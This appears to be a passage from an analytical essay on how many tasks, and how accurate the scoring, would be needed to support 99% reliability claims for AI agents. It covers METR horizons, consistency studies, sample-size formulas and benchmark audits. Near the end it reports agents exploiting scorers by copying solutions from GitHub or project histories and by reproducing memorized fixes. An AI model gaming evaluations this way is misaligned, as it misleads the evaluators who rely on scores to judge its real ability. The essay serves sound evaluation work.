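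The same model gives a rough answer for the two 99% agents at the start of this section. With Zhao's estimates for Opus 4.6, pass^8 would be about 98% at a task length where a single run succeeds 99% of the time. That is much closer to the 99% expected if failures were purely fixed than to the 92% expected if they were purely random. But the estimates come mostly from tasks that the agent often fails, so the 98% figure is an extrapolation, just as a calculated 99% horizon is. Failures on very easy tasks might well be random slips, which would bring pass^8 closer to 92%. Mahendrakar's preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), recommends publishing how success rates over repeated attempts vary from task to task, which would show directly how fixed the failures are.

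### Consistency outside METR's suite

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tests more broadly how agents behave when they repeat a task. In its final version, 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 each attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The second was τ-bench, limited to the 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off deliberate randomness in its output. They warn that this might overstate reliability, since an agent may need some randomness to perform at its best.

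The study scores how consistent each task's outcomes are as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. The preprint's formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its scores aren't comparable with the corrected ones. In the corrected results on Princeton's tracker, agents average between 0.55 and 0.87.

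Rabanser and colleagues describe this consistency as low, and say that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run. But the scores also imply that most failures recur on the same tasks. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of runs and has a consistency of 0.85. These two figures imply that the chance of two runs of the same task both succeeding is about 75%. It would be 64% if all failures were random and 80% if the same tasks failed every time.

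An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score isn't necessarily a good sign. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than several agents that succeed on over half their runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study suggests that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order.

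The study also changed the tasks slightly by making tool calls fail at random 20% of the time, altering details such as date formats and data field names, and having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. It scored each agent by dividing its success rate under each type of change by its normal success rate. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with failing tools, but only two did with paraphrased instructions, where the lowest score was 0.76. The drop from paraphrasing was larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

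An agent's sensitivity to wording can limit how well pass^k predicts its performance on recurring work. Every run of a benchmark task starts from identical instructions, but a manager who asks for the same report each month will probably phrase the request differently, and the data will have changed too. An agent that solved the task on every benchmark run might therefore fail in some months. These failures would look random to the manager even if each wording always gave the same result. Rewording a request might also let the agent complete a task that it always fails with the original wording.

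Reliability rose with accuracy in this study, but slowly. The tracker's reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well agents predict their own success. It was 0.69 for the least accurate agent and between 0.84 and 0.87 for the four most accurate, which succeeded on 75% to 80% of runs. Newer models became moderately more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, reliability barely improved, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although every new model was noticeably more accurate.

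Reliability needs its own measure even when an agent succeeds 99% of the time. An agent that fails at random has only a 37% chance of getting a job right all 100 times it comes up, while one that always fails on the same 1% of jobs has a 99% chance. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

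Running the same tasks more times can reveal random failures, but it can't reveal a task outside the suite that the agent always fails. A commenter in the LessWrong thread that Adams started made this point about METR's short tasks. METR doesn't have 1,000 different one-minute tasks, so it could at best run an agent 25 times on each of about 40. The commenter said GPT-5.1 would probably pass all 1,000 runs simply because the 40 tasks happened not to include any that it fails. An agent that always failed 2% of one-minute tasks and passed the rest would have a 45% chance of passing all 1,000 runs.

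## How many tasks would a 99% claim need?

METR says in the FAQ on its results page that it publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, these would have to be very short, and the answer would depend much more on choices of method and on a few broken tasks. Kwa gives a second explanation in his list of limitations for METR, where he asks for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. He doesn't explain the 300, but a standard calculation gives almost exactly that number.

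### A clean record on 299 tasks

Suppose an agent tries n tasks, once each, and succeeds on all of them. If its true success rate is R and one result is no guide to the next, the chance of this happening was R^n. For a success rate of 99% and 299 tasks, that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. An agent that fails more often than 1% of the time is even less likely to have a clean record, so 299 successes rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. For any success rate R and confidence C, the number of tasks is

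n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this formula to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. A 99% claim needs only 69 tasks at 50% confidence, compared with 459 at 99% confidence. But an agent that fails twice as often as claimed would pass the 69-task test a quarter of the time.

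An agent can fail a few tasks and still support the claim if the test is larger. The last two columns show how often a good agent would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing at a true 99.5% | Chance of passing at a true 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | almost 100% |

Even a good agent can easily fail the smallest test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the claim permits, but it would still fail at least once in 299 tasks nearly four times out of five. A single failure on a test of this size therefore means only that the test hasn't shown the agent to be above 99%, not that the agent is below it.

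The right size for a test depends on how far the agent's true success rate is above 99%. A developer who has reason to expect 99.9% can plan a test of 473 tasks, which the agent will probably pass. One who expects 99.5% needs about 1,900 tasks. If the true rate is exactly 99%, the agent has about a 5% chance of passing however large the test is, so an agent has to be clearly better than 99% for a test to be likely to show that it reaches 99%.

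Testers also have to fix the number of tasks in advance. Suppose they start with 299 tasks, extend the test to 473 if the agent fails one, and extend it to 628 if it fails another. An agent with a true rate of 99% then has a 9% chance of passing at some stage, instead of the 5% chance it would have in a single fixed-size test. Testing many agents causes the same problem. If ten agents with a true rate of 99% each take a fixed-size test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

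Locating a 99% horizon is harder than supporting a 99% claim, because it requires finding the task length at which the success rate falls to 99%. At that length an agent fails about three tasks in 300, and three failures in 300 are consistent with any success rate from 97.1% to 99.8%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% of its value takes about 96 failures, or about 9,600 tasks at a failure rate of 1%. Kwa's 300 tasks per band would be enough to show that a very good agent is above 99% in that band, but would locate the horizon only roughly.

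### Results that don't count in full

METR runs each agent six times on each of 228 tasks, which makes well over a thousand results. Most of them add little, because repeated runs of a task usually agree. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of results, which come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0, results in the same group are unrelated, and each counts as a separate result. If ρ is 1, they are always the same, and the whole group counts as one result.

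If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.8, six runs are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent runs. A hundred runs would be equivalent to 1.25. The correlation of 0.8 is an example, but the Princeton figures for the most accurate agent imply about 0.7, which would make six runs equivalent to 1.3. At 0.8, a test that needs 299 independent results would take 250 tasks with six runs each, so 1,250 extra runs reduce the number of tasks needed by only 49. At the same correlation, the LessWrong commenter's 1,000 runs, 25 on each of 40 one-minute tasks, would be equivalent to about 50 independent runs.

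The formula describes how precisely an average is known, and it is only approximate for a test that allows no failures. A test with no failures also can't show how correlated failures are. If an agent's rare failures on easy tasks are random slips, the correlation could be close to zero, and 50 tasks with six runs each would be enough. But a tester who wants to treat every run as independent needs evidence from elsewhere that the correlation is that low.

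Similar tasks shrink the effective sample in the same way. TH1.1's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of one to 20 tasks each. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, a family of 20 provides about as much information as two unrelated tasks. METR's weighting counts a family of nine as three tasks, which matches a correlation of 0.25.

What "99%" means also depends on how task families are weighted. Nguyen and Fithian scored their success curves with equal weight for every task, with equal weight for every family, and with METR's compromise between the two. If an agent failed every task in one family of 20 tasks and passed everything else, its failure rate would be 8.8% weighted by task and 1.3% weighted by family. Neither figure is right for a user unless the suite contains each kind of task in the same proportion as the user's workload.

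The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a definite population. METR says in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. When the suite changed, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of these shifts came from the choice of tasks and from chance differences between runs. A different mix of tasks could easily change a failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

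### What METR has, and what more would cost

Even if all 228 tasks in TH1.1 were the same length and unrelated, an agent that passed every one could still have a failure rate of up to 1.3%. If each task family counted only once, that limit would be 3.7%.

The suite has more very short tasks than tasks of any other length. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, counts 82 tasks of under four minutes, on which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time. If that amounts to two failures out of 82, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 91.5% to 99.7%, even if all the tasks are unrelated. So even these tasks can't show whether Opus 4.6 is above or below 99%. Also, 66 of the 82 are single steps that take a programmer seconds, so only 16 resemble a short piece of work.

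Longer tasks are scarcer. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, says the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, where the leading agents' 50% horizons lay for most of 2025. Six of the 14 took between two and four hours, and most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of those six, which the post gives as the reason the model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes. No successes in six attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 39%, so six tasks are a weak basis even for a 50% horizon.

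A suite that met Kwa's standard at every task length from one minute to about 17 hours would need 3,000 tasks, about 13 times as many as TH1.1 has. That range covers ten doublings in length, with 300 tasks for each.

Timing people on all 3,000 tasks would be expensive but not impossible. One attempt at one task from each of the ten bands takes about 24 hours in total, so one attempt at every task would take about 7,200 hours. METR typically gets about four attempts per task, which would bring the total to about 29,000 hours, compared with 2,529 for the original suite. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, half of it for the longest band.

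A single timing isn't enough to place a task in a band. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If a band spans one doubling, a single timing therefore has only about a one in three chance of correctly placing a task from the middle of the band. Four successful timings raise the chance to 63%, but testers fail about half their attempts, so four successes would take about eight attempts. Researchers' estimates are less accurate than timings, but METR has measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

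Money may not be the main obstacle to adding more long tasks. The bigger-benchmark post asks why METR doesn't simply pay for them, and LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that they are hard to make and require more than money. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but it was less representative of the kinds of task in the suite, and AI models partly mastered it before it was finished. Another commenter said that collecting human times for the existing tasks had taken several researcher-years and that the set was still incomplete. The commenter expected the difficulty of writing and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and mentioned less laborious alternatives under study, such as training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person.

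For a 99% horizon, though, the tasks that matter are short. If Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is somewhere between a few seconds and ten minutes, the four bands from 1 to 16 minutes would cover much of the range. Attempting each of the 1,200 tasks in those bands four times would take about 420 hours and cost about $21,000.

Writing the short tasks could still be difficult. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, also on LessWrong, argues that one-minute coding tasks are easy to define and score, since they may involve only a ten-line function. METR's FAQ says that very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. Both can be true, since one such task is easy to write, but 300 that differ from one another and resemble real work are much harder. Most one-minute office jobs rely on things the person already knows, and instructions that explained all of that would take longer to read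 than the job takes to do. Kwa insists on diversity because a narrower set could miss the type of task that the agent fails at in actual use.

METR has concentrated on longer tasks instead, because agents had nearly mastered TH1.1 by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks improve the estimate of the 50% horizon but add almost no evidence about 99% reliability.

A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle the company's recurring work needs only a sample of tasks from that work and a way to score the results. It doesn't need a complete suite, and it doesn't need to time anyone.

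### How much can a curve borrow from other lengths?

The figure of 3,000 tasks assumes each band is tested separately. A fitted success curve should need fewer tasks, because it uses results at all lengths to estimate the success rate at each one. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* checked how much this affects METR's 50% horizons by recalculating them using only tasks of similar length. The intervals became somewhat wider, and the overall trend hardly changed.

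At 99%, testing on longer tasks could reduce the number of tasks needed by even more, because failures are rare on short tasks and much more common on long ones. Suppose an agent fails 12 of 300 tasks that take 40 minutes, or 4%, and that its failure rate is proportional to task length. It should then fail 1% of ten-minute tasks. Measuring that rate directly with the same precision would take 1,200 ten-minute tasks, because the number of failures determines the precision.

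But the saving depends entirely on the assumed relationship between task length and failure rate. If the failure rate is proportional to length raised to the power of 0.6, which is about what METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies, the same 4% at 40 minutes means 1.7% at ten minutes, and a 99% claim would be false. Telling the two relationships apart would require failure data from ten-minute tasks, which the curve was supposed to make unnecessary.

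A weaker, safer assumption is that agents do no worse on shorter tasks than on longer ones. If so, completing 299 tasks of 15 minutes without a failure supports a 99% claim for shorter tasks too. The assumption is usually true on average, but it could fail for particular kinds of short task, such as those with terse instructions that are easy to misread. Testing a few dozen tasks at each shorter length would catch a large problem of this sort, but not a failure rate of 2%.

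Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a range of almost four doublings. A tester might also be able to pool those tasks, then, and use 300 for the whole range instead of nearly 1,200. But for an agent near 99%, a difference in difficulty too small to show up in their curve could mean a failure rate of 1.4% instead of 0.7%.

Nguyen and Fithian also pool results across agents, estimating each task's difficulty from all 26 AI systems. This helps identify tasks that are hard for every agent, but it can't reveal a task that only a new agent fails. A test of a new agent therefore still has to include enough tasks that that agent has attempted itself.

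### Cars and aircraft

In other fields, a 99% success rate would count as low. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many test tasks, so an agent would have to complete 2,995 tasks without a failure to support a 99.9% claim, and 29,956 to support a 99.99% claim. Engineers who work on vehicles and aircraft need many more nines than that.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles as their standard. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

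In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for computers that control aircraft. If the software may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, one computer would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before they could expect its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

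| Claim | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds on 99% of tasks | 1 in 100 tasks | 299 tasks |
| Agent succeeds on 99.9% of tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 tasks |
| Car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers | 77 in 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Car causes no more deaths than human drivers | 1.09 in 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
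| Aircraft software is safe enough to fly | 1 in a billion flights | 3 billion flights |

Butler and Finelli call any system that fails more than once in 1,000 hours "low reliability". An agent that failed 1% of tasks that take a person an hour would fail about once per 100 hours of human work, which would put it in that class. The statistical barrier they describe doesn't apply at this level. They also found that testing is feasible even at very low failure rates when a system gets few inputs in real use but testers can run through them quickly. Agents fit that description fairly well. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take only about a day, although repairs and checks for cheating extend this to a week or two.

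A car being tested meets different traffic on every mile, and anyone can tell when it has crashed, but somebody has to write each of an agent's test tasks and decide whether the result is right. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's result often takes longer than running the program.

Testers can also fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward, but reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults show up early, and the rest take longer to find.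 In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### What earlier evidence can save

Most people who test a new agent already have some idea how good it is. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing such prior knowledge can replace. For someone with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Similarly, an agent that has completed 299 tasks without a failure has an even chance of completing the next 299 without one.

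A tester can express prior knowledge as a number of clean tasks credited to the agent before the test begins. With the simplest choice of starting beliefs, the credited and actual tasks must total 299. The confidence the tester must already have in the 99% claim is then as follows.

| Clean tasks in the new test | Confidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 200 | 63% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 30 | 93% |

Thirty tasks are enough only if the tester is already almost convinced that the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for aircraft-like requirements, where a thousand hours of testing adds so little that practically all of the final confidence has to come from the tester's initial belief.

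The record of earlier versions can provide some of the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a developer's method will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it. Five earlier agents that each turned out to be 99% reliable would therefore justify 86% confidence in the sixth, which would then need only a little over 100 tasks without a failure, cutting the test by about two thirds. But someone would have had to establish the reliability of the first five, and the sixth would have to resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Similarity is at least as hard to measure for AI models, whose developers may change the training data, the methods and the surrounding software all at once.

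Existing evidence reduces the number of test tasks needed much more if it rules out success rates just below 99%. Suppose a tester knows that an agent either has a particular fault, which would make it fail 5% of the time, or is 99.9% reliable, and considers both equally likely. Completing 59 tasks without a failure is then enough for 95% confidence that the fault is absent. Engineers can sometimes justify an assumption like this, for instance when an agent's failures all come from one tool that either works or doesn't. It would be hard to defend for a general-purpose agent, which has many small causes of failure.

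Experts are rarely certain of their claims about reliability, so the chance that an agent fails can be higher than an expert claims (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). If an expert is 95% sure that an agent fails at most 1% of the time, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise, the chance of failure on the next task could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. If the expert is 99.5% sure, it could still be as high as about 1.5%. To guarantee a 99% chance of success, the expert would have to be nearly certain of a stronger claim, for example 99.5% sure that the agent fails at most 0.5% of the time.

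Different kinds of evidence add up, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend combining them formally so that others can check the reasoning. They expected this to help only modestly for systems that must almost never fail. For a 99% claim, it could reduce the number of tasks needed by a couple of hundred, which matters when each one takes days to write and test.

Changes to the agent can cancel that saving. If an agent fails one of 299 tasks and its developer corrects the fault, passing the same tasks on a second attempt shows mainly that the correction worked. The developer chose the correction to pass that test, and it may have introduced a new fault that the old tasks don't reveal. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. An agent would likewise need a new sample of tasks after a correction, and another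 each time the developer replaces the model.

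## How accurate do the tasks and their scoring have to be?

The sample sizes in the last section assume that every recorded pass or fail is correct. Some are wrong because a task is broken, its instructions are unfair or its scoring program makes mistakes, and the share of results that are wrong for these reasons is called label noise. In a list of limitations for METR, Kwa says that a 99% horizon requires label noise far below 1%. If 2% of tasks at every length are broken, even a perfect agent scores only 98% at each length, so METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

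The same fault would hardly affect a 50% horizon, since it would only turn a 50% success rate into 49%.

### Good work marked wrong and bad work passed

Let p be the agent's true success rate, e the share of good work that the scorer marks wrong, and g the share of bad work that it passes. Then

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)g

For a perfect agent, p is 1 and the observed rate is 1 − e, which is 98% in Kwa's example. An imperfect agent's score rises when the scorer passes bad work. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time and the scorer passes 70% of its failures, the observed rate is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.7, or 99.1%. The agent appears to meet a 99% claim but fails three times as often as that claim allows.

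At a true rate of 99%, each percentage point of e lowers the score by about one point, while each point of g raises it by only a hundredth of a point. Even a small e therefore makes a true 99% claim very hard to support. Here is how it affects the 299-task test, which allows no failures:

| Good work marked wrong | Chance that a 99.9% reliable agent passes |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 0.1% | 55% |
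| 0.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

"Far below 1%" therefore means something like 0.1%, or less than one faulty task in a test of this size.

The share of failures that the scorer passes, g, has to be much larger to do damage, but the damage is worse because a false claim of reliability can then pass. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of completing 299 tasks with no recorded failures if the scoring is correct. If the scorer passes 70% of failures, the chance is 1 in 15. A tester who knows g can compensate with a longer test. With a g of 70%, a true failure rate of 1% produces a recorded failure rate of only 0.3%, and ruling that out takes 998 tasks without a recorded failure.

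### What audits have found

Faulty tasks do the most harm on easy benchmarks, where models make few real errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) made cleaned "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected every question that any model got wrong, and either corrected the answer or dropped the question. One arithmetic problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but its official answer was 2.

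In a sample of 300 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, 27 were faulty, or 9%, although the paper's text gives 5%. Cleaning the sample reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. On SVAMP, a simpler set, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. About half of the GSM8K errors were real, and the average model still failed 1.9% of the cleaned problems. Developers had often attributed the last few errors on such benchmarks to noise and moved on to harder tests. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

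The GSM8K figures also imply that models gave the official answer to about 22 of the 27 faulty problems. An agent can pass a faulty task, so a benchmark's share of faulty tasks is not the same as e.

Tasks for agents have more parts that can go wrong, including the software installed on the machine and the program that checks the result. Auditors have found more faults in them:

| Benchmark | Faulty tasks | What the auditors inspected |
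|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (sample) | 9% | Questions that at least one model missed |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16% | Tasks that one model often failed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | Tasks flagged by an automatic filter |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31% | All tasks, with user reports and past runs |
| 168 benchmarks together | 26% | The definition of every task audited |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Three experts reviewed each task before its release. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the instructions, so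 many correct solutions fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, a problem the agents found in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

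The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to read the definitions of 34,285 tasks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. People who checked 56 of these faults fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so the true share may be lower. The method also misses faults. A version that read records of agents' runs found only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. Leaving out flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

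In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks instead of removing them. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks and retested 19 agents, whose scores moved by up to 12 percentage points. Most of the change came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% once the scorer accepted valid solutions. Other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. The ranking of the agents barely changed, which is reassuring for someone choosing between them, but a claim of 99% reliability depends on the score itself.

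The time limit affects the score too. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another, and most of this gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time. A 99% claim should therefore state the time limit, and users who stop the agent sooner can't rely on the claim.

### Why the share of wrong verdicts changes with the agent

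Agents that operate websites and desktop programs have similar scoring problems. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22%. In most of these cases the agent had done the task but the scorer had rejected the result. In the others the task was impossible. One, for example, asked for the battery level of a machine with no battery data.

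That 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't go into the formula as e. It also depends on how good the agents are. Suppose 2% of tasks are broken and nobody can pass them. If an agent fails 40% of all tasks, broken tasks account for one in 20 of its failures. If a better agent fails only 1% of the sound tasks, broken tasks account for about two in three of its failures. A recorded failure is therefore weaker evidence about an agent the closer that agent comes to 99%.

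Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% on METR's tasks of under four minutes. A perfect agent would get that score if one task in 50 were broken, and so would an agent that failed one task in 50 when all the tasks were sound. To find out whether the agent or the tasks were at fault, someone would have to read the failed runs and check the tasks.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

A test can run as intended and still pass work that nobody would use, as happened among the 15 pull requests described earlier. They come from METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small comparison of automatic tests with human review, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs on 18 real software tasks. Only four of the 15 pull requests had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate reliably how often a pass is wrong. One of the four lacked some of the core functionality, and all four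 lacked adequate tests of their own.

The larger comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for more work, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

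After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some broke other code or didn't fix the problem, but others were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

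Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% satisfied the maintainers. If the maintainers would have rejected everything that failed the tests, the tests passed about 45% of the work the maintainers found unacceptable. In that case, g is 0.45, and an agent with a true success rate of 98.2% would appear to succeed 99% of the time.

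The maintainers' decisions can't set the standard for a 99% claim either. If the adopted human changes were all good enough, a single maintainer rejects 32% of good work. Three such maintainers deciding by majority vote would still reject 24%, even if their mistakes were independent. A 99% claim needs a definition of success on which competent reviewers almost always agree, such as "fixes the reported fault and breaks nothing else". "Fit to adopt" may be closer to what the user wants, but reviewers disagree about it too often to support a 99% claim.

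### Runs that exploit the scorer

An agent can also pass without doing the work, for example by finding the answer online. Each of these runs is bad work that the scorer passed, so it raises g. METR has staff flag suspicious runs by hand, in addition to the automatic checks described earlier.

An exploit that nobody flags stays in the data as a success, and METR's description of the procedure doesn't give the share of exploits it catches. In several runs from METR's 2025 comparison, the agent had found the human solution on the code-sharing site GitHub. METR excluded these runs, then read every other run on the same tasks by hand and found a few more that it had missed. SWE-Bench Pro had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped it after finding that some models had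 copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

Models can also pass tasks by reproducing solutions memorized in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from its memory of the software's release notes. The code may be good, but such a success is weak evidence that the model can do new work.

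When the target is 99%, it matters whether a tester excludes runs in which the agent exploited the scorer or counts them as failures. Suppose an agent does the work properly on 297 of 300 tasks and exploits the scorer on the other three. If the tester excludes those three, the agent has a perfect record on 297 tasks, which is almost enough for a 99% claim. If the tester counts them as failures, the agent's observed success rate is 99%, which is far from enough to show that its true rate is above 99%. Counting them as failures is safer, unless the same shortcut would be acceptable in real use.

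### Errors in human times

A time horizon can be wrong even if every task is scored correctly, because the human times contain errors. A single timing is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and Barry's research note for METR reports that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has no usable timing for 29% of its 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and uses an expert's estimate for those.

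These errors put tasks in the wrong length band, which affects high success rates more than low ones. If a one-hour task is labeled as ten minutes, the agent's failures on it count against its record on ten-minute tasks. Two-minute tasks mislabeled as ten minutes can't offset those failures, because the agent rarely fails real ten-minute tasks anyway.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is proportional to task length and is 1% for tasks that take ten minutes. Suppose also that a task's labeled length is as likely to be too long by any given factor as too short by the same factor. With errors of the size Barry found, the agent would score 98.3% on tasks labeled ten minutes if the labels were researchers' estimates, 98.6% if they came from one timing per task, and 98.9% if they came from four.

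Barry tried to correct for these errors with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the existing errors out of the data, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, using larger ones for estimates than for timings. He made 200 altered datasets at each level of added error and fitted the success curve to each. He then described the results with a simple formula:

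horizon with added error = observed horizon × exp(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added error, as a multiple of the error already in the data, and b is fitted to the results. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, doubling the error shortens the 80% horizon by about 8%, so removing the error should lengthen it by about 9%, from 70 to 76 minutes. Removing the error should also shorten the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

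Barry suggests that 80% horizons for models in general should perhaps be about 20% longer, but he can't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. The correction can also shorten a horizon. When all models share one slope, it makes Opus 4.6's 80% horizon 6% shorter.

Barry didn't apply the method at 99%. Fitting METR's curve to his two corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 would give a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds instead of 19. That figure depends on extrapolating twice, from added error to none and then from 80% to 99%. Barry also treated the times as exact for tasks that take people seconds. This makes almost no difference to the horizons he studied, but a 99% horizon of a minute or less would depend heavily on those tasks.

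### The danger of checking only the failures

When an agent fails a few tasks out of hundreds, checking whether those tasks were fair takes little work and often reveals real faults. But it corrects only the errors that lowered the agent's score, because tasks the agent wrongly passed go unchecked.

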